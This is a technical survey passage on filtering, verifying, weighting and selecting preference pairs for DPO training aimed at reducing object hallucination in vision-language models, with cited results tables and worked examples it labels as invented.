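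*ELTEX* (2025), a framework for generating specialised text, gives the usual rule for removing near-duplicates. A program compares the texts' embeddings and keeps a new text only if its highest similarity to any text already in the dataset is below a threshold. The next table applies this rule to four prompts about the photograph of the dog on the sofa, using invented similarities.

| Prompt | Highest similarity to a kept prompt | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.80 |
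|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the dog on the sofa? | none yet | keep | keep |
| What is the colour of the dog on the sofa? | 0.97 | remove | remove |
| What colour is the cat on the sofa? | 0.88 | keep | remove |
| Is there a lamp in the room? | 0.45 | keep | keep |

The lower threshold removes the question about the cat, the only one of the four that wrongly assumes an object is in the photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B almost always fails on such questions, so this one may be the most useful.

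*CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting text into single claims, reports that at a similarity threshold of 0.80, "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" can count as duplicates, so the researchers used 0.92. In data for reducing factual errors, the lower threshold could remove second and third questions on a topic, but those questions still helped a great deal in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

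The right threshold depends on the embedding model and the kind of text. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, uses 0.8. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looks for training examples that duplicate test problems, puts the practical cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer therefore has to read some pairs on either side of a threshold to check it.

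The deduplication method also affects coverage of rare domains. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compares embeddings with SimHash, which turns each text into a short string of bits and counts the bits that differ. On the same prompts, SimHash discarded 6.8% and embeddings 14.7%. Rare domains lost 3.9% with SimHash and 11.6% with embeddings. SimHash also left fewer near-duplicates (2.1% against 4.6%), so it did not preserve rare domains simply by deleting less.

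*Fine-T2I* uses embeddings because its machine-written prompts often share a template and differ in one important detail, and methods based on overlapping wording can delete such prompts. Questions about hallucination often have the same pattern. For example, "Is there a lamp in the image?" and "Is there a cat in the image?" differ in one word. Comparing the image, the object and the type of error directly may be safer for such questions.

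Khayatan and colleagues also compare the embeddings of the two answers in each pair, and discard the pair if they are too similar. This removes paraphrases, but changing "lamp" to "cat" may barely alter an embedding, so the filter could also discard pairs with a clean one-word contrast. The researchers acknowledge that length and phrasing affect the measure.

### Checking facts with two verifiers

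AVES-DPO, the self-correction method of Lim and colleagues, accepts a label only if two verifiers agree. An object is factual if both find it in the photograph, a hallucination if neither does, and ambiguous otherwise.

Some invented figures show how agreement helps, and where it helps least. Suppose that the verifiers make independent mistakes:

- On easy objects, each is wrong 10% of the time. They agree on the right label in 81% of cases and on the wrong one in 1%, so about 1.2% of the accepted labels are wrong. The other 18% of cases remain ambiguous.
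- On difficult objects, each is wrong 30% of the time. They agree on the right label in 49% of cases and on the wrong one in 9%, so about 16% of the accepted labels are wrong. The other 42% remain ambiguous.

The check therefore loses more of the difficult cases and still leaves more errors among those it accepts. If the verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, fewer cases are ambiguous but more of the accepted labels are wrong. This could happen in AVES-DPO, because both vision-language models that settle disputes between the object detectors are from the Qwen3-VL family.

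The rewriting loop also discards a description if LLaVA-1.5-7B fails to rewrite it successfully in three attempts. If each attempt passed half the time for simple photographs and a tenth of the time for crowded ones, the loop would keep 87.5% of the descriptions of simple photographs and 27% of those of crowded ones. A dataset that started with equal numbers of each would end up with 76% simple photographs.

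Longer descriptions are also less likely to pass, because a single error makes a description fail. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right, a description with 10 statements passes 60% of the time and one with 20 passes 36% of the time. This could bias the preferred answers towards shorter descriptions, and may be one reason AMBER Cover falls after training on them.

Lim and colleagues do not report how many examples the pipeline discarded or what those examples showed. Some probably showed objects too small, blurry or dark to identify, since the researchers told the vision-language models to answer "unclear" in those cases. The policy probably makes many of its mistakes on such objects.

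To test the two stages of object checking, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three datasets of the same size.

| Object check | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ | AMBER descriptions with an invented object | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors, then vision-language models | 12.2% | 12.6% | 40.8% |
| Detectors only | 16.6% | 12.8% | 40.9% |
| Vision-language models only | 19.8% | 17.0% | 44.7% |

Lim and colleagues write that using the detectors alone makes descriptions less rich, but adding the second stage did not change Cover. That stage improved $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ by 4.4 points on 500 images but barely changed the AMBER result, so its benefit is uncertain. The detectors had a clearer effect, reducing hallucination on both tests but lowering Cover by about four points.

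Requiring agreement also leaves some faulty pairs, since GPT-4o's judgment differed from the label on about one in nine of the finished pairs it compared.

### Ranking with a scorer

*Synth-Align*, by Wijaya and colleagues, uses one reward model to rank the generated images and another to rank the answers, instead of passing or failing each candidate.

Wijaya and colleagues checked how often the image scorer ImageReward and CLIP ranked the same image highest. The two agreed on the best of four images for 36.8% of scenes, against 25% by chance. Their top two images overlapped by 59.5%, against 50% by chance, and their top three by 79.1%, against 75%. This overlap is only a little better than chance, though the researchers call it significant.

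The disagreement may not matter much when the four images are about equally good. In one example, two pictures of a train crossing a bridge scored 2.08 and 2.15. In 100 comparisons between the two methods' choices, GPT-4o rated ImageReward's image better 53 times and CLIP's 37 times, with 10 ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the answer scorer, ArmoRM, has no access to the image. It is a version of Llama-3-8B, a text model, so it can reward a clear, coherent description but cannot check whether the objects described are in the image.

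If the scorer also receives the question, it gets indirect evidence about the image, because GPT-4o writes the question from the scene description used to generate the image. This helps when the image matches the description. But when the image generator leaves out an object the question mentions, an answer that assumes the object is present may score higher than one that correctly reports it missing. Training on such a pair would teach the policy to rely on the question over the image.

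The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are roughly what one would expect from such a scorer. On MMHal-Bench, where a GPT-4 model grades free-form answers, the average score rose from 2.36 to 3.49 and the hallucination rate fell from 51% to 25%. The CHAIR score on AMBER barely changed, but POPE accuracy improved, so the training changed more than the model's style.

Ranking within each prompt helps coverage because every prompt can still supply a pair. It can therefore also keep a pair when all four images are poor or every answer is wrong. A minimum score would remove these pairs, but it would again lose difficult subjects. A judge that sees the image, as in Nam and Jeong's method, addresses the problem more directly.

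### Choosing the rejected answer

When the policy generates many answers to a prompt, researchers usually take the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Sampling more answers should improve the preferred one, but it also makes the rejected one more extreme.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether the lowest-scoring answer makes the best rejected answer. They sampled 200 answers per prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and the five with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that prompt's scores. These seven answers form 21 pairs. The researchers built a separate dataset for each type of pair and trained four models on each dataset with DPO.

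The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of following instructions. In every column, the preferred answer is the one with the highest score.

| Policy | Rejected answer: lowest of 200 | Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | Near $\mu-\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 16.8% | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% | 47.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, fine-tuned | 15.9% | 19.6% | 17.3% |
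| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 33.5% | 34.2% | 31.7% |

Taking the rejected answer from $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best for all four models, though the gain for Mistral-7B-Instruct was too small to distinguish from chance. Pairs whose two answers had similar scores did much worse. With the preferred answer from $\mu+2\sigma$ and the rejected answer from $\mu+\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 34.6%.

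Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers is probably unusual in some obvious way, such as being garbled or off topic, so the policy can learn to rank the pair correctly without learning much about the mistakes it usually makes.

For practical use, the researchers recommend using the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all the samples as the preferred one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. If scores follow a normal distribution, though, it lies on average at about $\mu-1.2\sigma$, while the worst of 200 lies at about $\mu-2.7\sigma$. The rule probably works because a rejected answer that scores between one and two standard deviations below the mean is good enough for most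 of the models.

With 400 samples per prompt, this rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual choice. But an earlier project had reached 48.2% with the usual choice and only five samples per prompt, so the rule mainly prevents the drop in win rate that comes with extra sampling.

AlpacaEval 2 does not measure hallucination, so we can only guess whether the result applies to hallucination data. A description with eight invented objects may be easy to reject because it is strange, while one with a single plausible invention, such as a cat, is closer to the errors the policy usually makes. The closest evidence on truthfulness is that Xiao and colleagues saw no decline on TruthfulQA, among other tests.

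*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses diversity to choose between candidates. A reward model scores several answers to a prompt, and the method forms a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the high-scoring group, and the rejected answer is the most typical one in the low-scoring group. This counteracts preference training's tendency to favour typical text. The extra risk in hallucination data is that an answer may be unusual because it contains an invented detail that the judge missed.

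### Training on only the relevant sentences

Discarding every pair with a false sentence in the preferred answer or a true one in the rejected answer would waste most long answers. Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, keeps the pair and leaves the misleading sentences out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i\in T_w}\log\rho(s_i)-\sum_{j\in F_l}\log\rho(s_j)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

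Here $T_w$ contains the true sentences of the preferred answer and $F_l$ the false sentences of the rejected one. $\rho(s)$ is the ratio from the DPO loss, computed for a single sentence.

Suppose the preferred description of the photograph mentions the dog, the lamp and a clock that isn't there, each in its own sentence. The rejected one mentions the rug and a cat that isn't there. Plain DPO makes the sentence about the clock more likely and the one about the rug less likely. The masked version makes only the dog and lamp sentences more likely, and only the cat sentence less likely.

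The next table compares the two losses for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the test questions.

| Training | Correct sentences | False sentences | Share correct (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Masked DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Masked DPO increased the number of correct sentences, perhaps because it no longer penalized true statements in rejected answers, while plain DPO slightly reduced it. The mask therefore did not work by making the model write less. The gain was smaller on FActScore, at 2.1 points. FActScore is a more independent measure than ANAH-v2, which also supplied the labels for the mask.

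The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the mask. Gu and colleagues also tested FactTune, an earlier method that uses plain DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore. It reached 56.8%, while plain DPO on pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 reached 68.4%. Training on the pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 gave slightly better results even when FActScore was the test, at 23.4% against 22.7%.

Masking has two limits. First, a false sentence stays in the context for the true sentences that follow it, so the policy learns to produce those sentences after an error. Second, text shared by both answers no longer cancels out as it does in plain DPO. If both answers begin with the same true sentence about the dog, the masked loss counts it only in the preferred answer, so the policy can lower the loss by making that sentence more likely, without learning anything about the cat.

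### Giving difficult pairs more weight

*DA-DPO* keeps every pair but changes how strongly each one affects training. The researchers argue that models fit the easy pairs quickly and then keep adjusting to them, which moves the policy away from its starting point without teaching it finer distinctions.

They held out a tenth of a 180,000-pair dataset and sorted the held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty. During training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's preference for the better answer grew faster on the easiest pairs than on the hardest. This would happen with almost any sensible measure of difficulty. The drop in general ability after plain DPO is better evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show that easy pairs were the cause.

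The method estimates difficulty with two existing models:

1. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image. A large gap in favour of the preferred answer suggests an easy pair.
2. LLaVA-1.5-7B computes the log-probability of each answer. Again, a large gap in favour of the preferred answer suggests an easy pair.
3. The method converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1, according to where it falls among all the pairs. It averages the two numbers, giving more weight to the model that more often favours the preferred answer.
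4. It adds 1 to the average. The result, $\hat\beta$, is close to 1 for the hardest pairs and close to 2 for the easiest.

Both estimates have weaknesses. CLIP accepts only a limited length of text, so the researchers cut off the end of long answers, where invented objects are most common. LLaVA's log-probabilities are sums over all the words, so a pair can look difficult just because its preferred answer is longer.

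The loss on a pair becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat\beta m)$, where $m$ is the DPO margin defined earlier, and its gradient with respect to $m$ has magnitude $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta m)$.

| Margin $m$ | Push on a hard pair ($\hat\beta=1$) | Push on an easy pair ($\hat\beta=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

At the start, easy pairs get twice the weight of hard pairs. Their weight falls below that of the hard pairs only once the policy clearly ranks the easy pairs correctly. The method therefore works more like an early stop on easy pairs than like giving them less weight, which is how the paper describes it.

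The next table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. GQA and SEED-Bench test general understanding of images.

| Measure | Untrained | Plain DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER descriptions with an invented object | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| AMBER Cover | 51.0% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ | 54.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| GQA accuracy | 62.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| SEED-Bench accuracy | 66.1% | 57.8% | 64.8% |
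| MME perception score | 1,511 | 1,409 | 1,407 |

DA-DPO reduced hallucination with only a small loss of Cover compared with plain DPO. It recovered most of the lost ability on GQA and SEED-Bench but not on MME. The plain DPO results come from a model that another project released, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

The newer LLaVA-OneVision-7B also hallucinated less with DA-DPO than with plain DPO, with invented objects in 51.8% of its descriptions instead of 59.0%. Its Cover fell from 74.8% before training to 66.5% with plain DPO and 64.1% with DA-DPO. On 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, whose answers GPT-4V had rated, DA-DPO lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object from 34.5% to 29.7%.

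The researchers also tried removing easy pairs altogether. With 10%, 25% and 50% removed, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ was 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7%. Accuracy on SEED-Bench was 50.3%, 51.1% and 52.2%, well below the 57.8% for plain DPO on all the pairs. They attribute the weak results to a loss of diversity and coverage, but they measured neither. If lost coverage were the cause, removing half the pairs should lower SEED-Bench accuracy more than removing a tenth, but it lowered it slightly less. The difference from the released model's training seems a more likely explanation.

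In another test, the researchers trained on one quarter of the data at a time. When LLaVA estimated difficulty, the second-hardest quarter gave the best $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$, at 42.3%, and the hardest gave 46.7%. The researchers suspect that the hardest quarter contains many pairs whose rejected answer is correct. This is plausible, because a mislabelled pair tends to have a gap in the wrong direction and so looks very difficult. When CLIP estimated difficulty, however, the hardest quarter was the best, at 41.3%, and the easiest was the worst, at 52.7%. Difficulty weighting is therefore safest after the labels have been checked.

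### Giving clear contrasts more weight

Khayatan and colleagues weight their pairs on nearly the opposite principle. GPT-5-mini compares the two answers and gives the pair a weight of 1 if they mean almost the same, 2 if they mention the same objects but differ in details, and 3 if one mentions an object that the other does not. They then divide each weight by the average for that type of task, so that the weighting doesn't favor any type of task.

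The two principles conflict most clearly on near-paraphrases, which DA-DPO rates as difficult and GPT-5-mini rates as uninformative. They can agree on other pairs. For example, the lamp and the cat differ clearly in meaning, but a weak model may still have trouble identifying which one is in the photograph.

| Model | Weighting | Rejects a false assumption | Recognises present objects | Denies plausible absent objects | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ |
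|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | no | 83.5% | 87.4% | 76.5% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | yes | 84.7% | 84.3% | 81.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | no | 80.4% | 93.4% | 83.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | yes | 82.8% | 92.0% | 84.8% | 19.4% |

Weighting made LLaVA more likely to say that an object was absent and made its descriptions slightly worse. Qwen2-VL-7B improved on descriptions too, but its weighted version also used a different batch size and other different settings, so the weights may not have caused the improvement.

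In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of contrast, Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs with a score of 2, on 9,000 with a score of 3, and on an even mix of the same size. The model trained on score-2 pairs rejected 64% of false assumptions and recognised 88% of present objects. With score-3 pairs, it rejected 81% and recognised 75%, and with the mix, it rejected 79% and recognised 81%. The preferred answer says "no" more often in score-3 pairs, so the model learns to deny more often as well as to answer more accurately. The mix kept nearly all of the gain on false assumptions with about half the loss on present objects.

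Weighting also affects coverage, even though it removes no pairs. Within a set of descriptions, a pair with an invented object counts 1.5 times as much as one with a wrong colour. Dividing the weights by the task average preserves this ratio, so the policy effectively trains on a dataset with fewer attribute errors.

### Selecting a varied subset

A developer with more pairs than the training budget allows can choose a subset that is both good and varied. A common approach starts with the best pair and adds one at a time. At each step, a simple version picks the candidate $i$ with the highest value of

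$$q_i+\lambda\min_{j\in S}d(i,j)$$

where $q_i$ is the pair's quality score, $S$ is the set chosen so far and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between two pairs, usually between their embeddings. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts.

The invented example below selects three of five pairs with $\lambda=0.5$. The pair with the highest quality, A, goes in first.

| Pair | Quality | Distance to A | Value in step 2 | Value in step 3 |
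|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog on a sofa, added cat | 0.95 | – | chosen | chosen |
| B: another dog on a sofa, added cat | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C: dog on a bed, wrong colour | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.05 | **1.05** |
| D: tractors in a field, wrong number | 0.75 | 0.9 | **1.20** | chosen |
| E: garbled image, meaningless answers | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In step 3, the distance is measured to A or D, whichever is nearer. E is nearer to D, at a distance of 0.9, while B and C are still nearer to A. The selected pairs are A, D and C. Selecting by quality alone would have given A, B and C, two of which are nearly identical. Selecting by distance alone would have given A, E and D, because a garbled photograph is the furthest from a normal one.

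*DIVE* (2025), a method for training a model repeatedly on its own answers, runs into this last problem. The researchers found that selecting for diversity alone can lower accuracy, so they remove extreme outliers before selecting. Applying this remedy to a whole dataset could also remove a rare subject. If the pool contains only one picture of tractors, a program that uses only distances may remove it along with the garbled image.

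*Less is More* (2025) selects for coverage in a different way. An example covers every other example whose similarity to it is above a threshold, and the algorithm repeatedly picks the example that adds the most coverage. A search sets this threshold so that the chosen number of examples covers a set share of the pool. The method favours crowded regions, so it tends to leave out garbled outliers. But if the share is below 100%, it can also leave out other isolated examples, including those on the rarest subjects.

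*Data-DPO* (2026) adds a third criterion, whether an example suits the model that will train on it. It learns to score this from comparisons between training examples, using a loss similar to DPO's. It then builds the subset one example at a time, based on this score, a separate quality score and the diversity the example would add.

Any method of selecting pairs needs to be compared with a random subset of the same size. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes this comparison for online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers during training. It changes only the judge and the selection method, keeping the prompts, generation method and budget fixed. Random selection was a strong competitor, as the title indicates.

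None of the hallucination experiments described so far compares a varied subset with a random one. Khayatan and colleagues used a distance-based algorithm, but only to choose photographs for their benchmark. For training, they drew 20,000 pairs from a pool with more than 100,000 questions, using fixed shares for each type of task. LLaVA-1.5-7B's results levelled off at around 20,000 pairs, so the rest of the pool would probably have added little. Fixed shares are simpler than a distance measure and keep each known category represented, but they don't prevent repetition within a category.

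### What filters can and cannot repair

The methods in this section address different faults, and most of them can do some damage to coverage.

| Method | What it can repair | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicates | repetition | pairs that differ in one important detail |
| Two verifiers | false preferred answers | difficult images and long descriptions |
| Ranking within a prompt | a poor choice among good candidates | little, but it keeps prompts with no good candidate |
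| Masking sentences | mixed answers | little, if the sentence labels are right |
| Weighting | too much training on some pairs | the balance between error types |
| Selecting a subset | an uneven mix | rare subjects or overall quality, depending on the rule |

Filtering, selecting and weighting cannot add a topic that the generator never produced. In the counting example, 10,000 pairs covered 704 of 1,000 topics, and the other 296 would still be missing after any of these steps. Weights are also a poor substitute for new pairs on a rare topic. If a topic has two pairs, giving each a weight of 10 makes the same two images count ten times as much in the policy's training, along with any error in either pair.

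Filters can still show a developer where to generate more data. If a pipeline records its rejection rate for each topic, a high rate suggests that the finished dataset will have too few pairs on that topic. The developer can then generate more, or send the rejected pairs to a stronger judge or a person. Rejection rates only reveal gaps in topics the generator attempted at least once. To find topics it never attempted, the developer needs a list of intended topics drawn up independently of the generated data.
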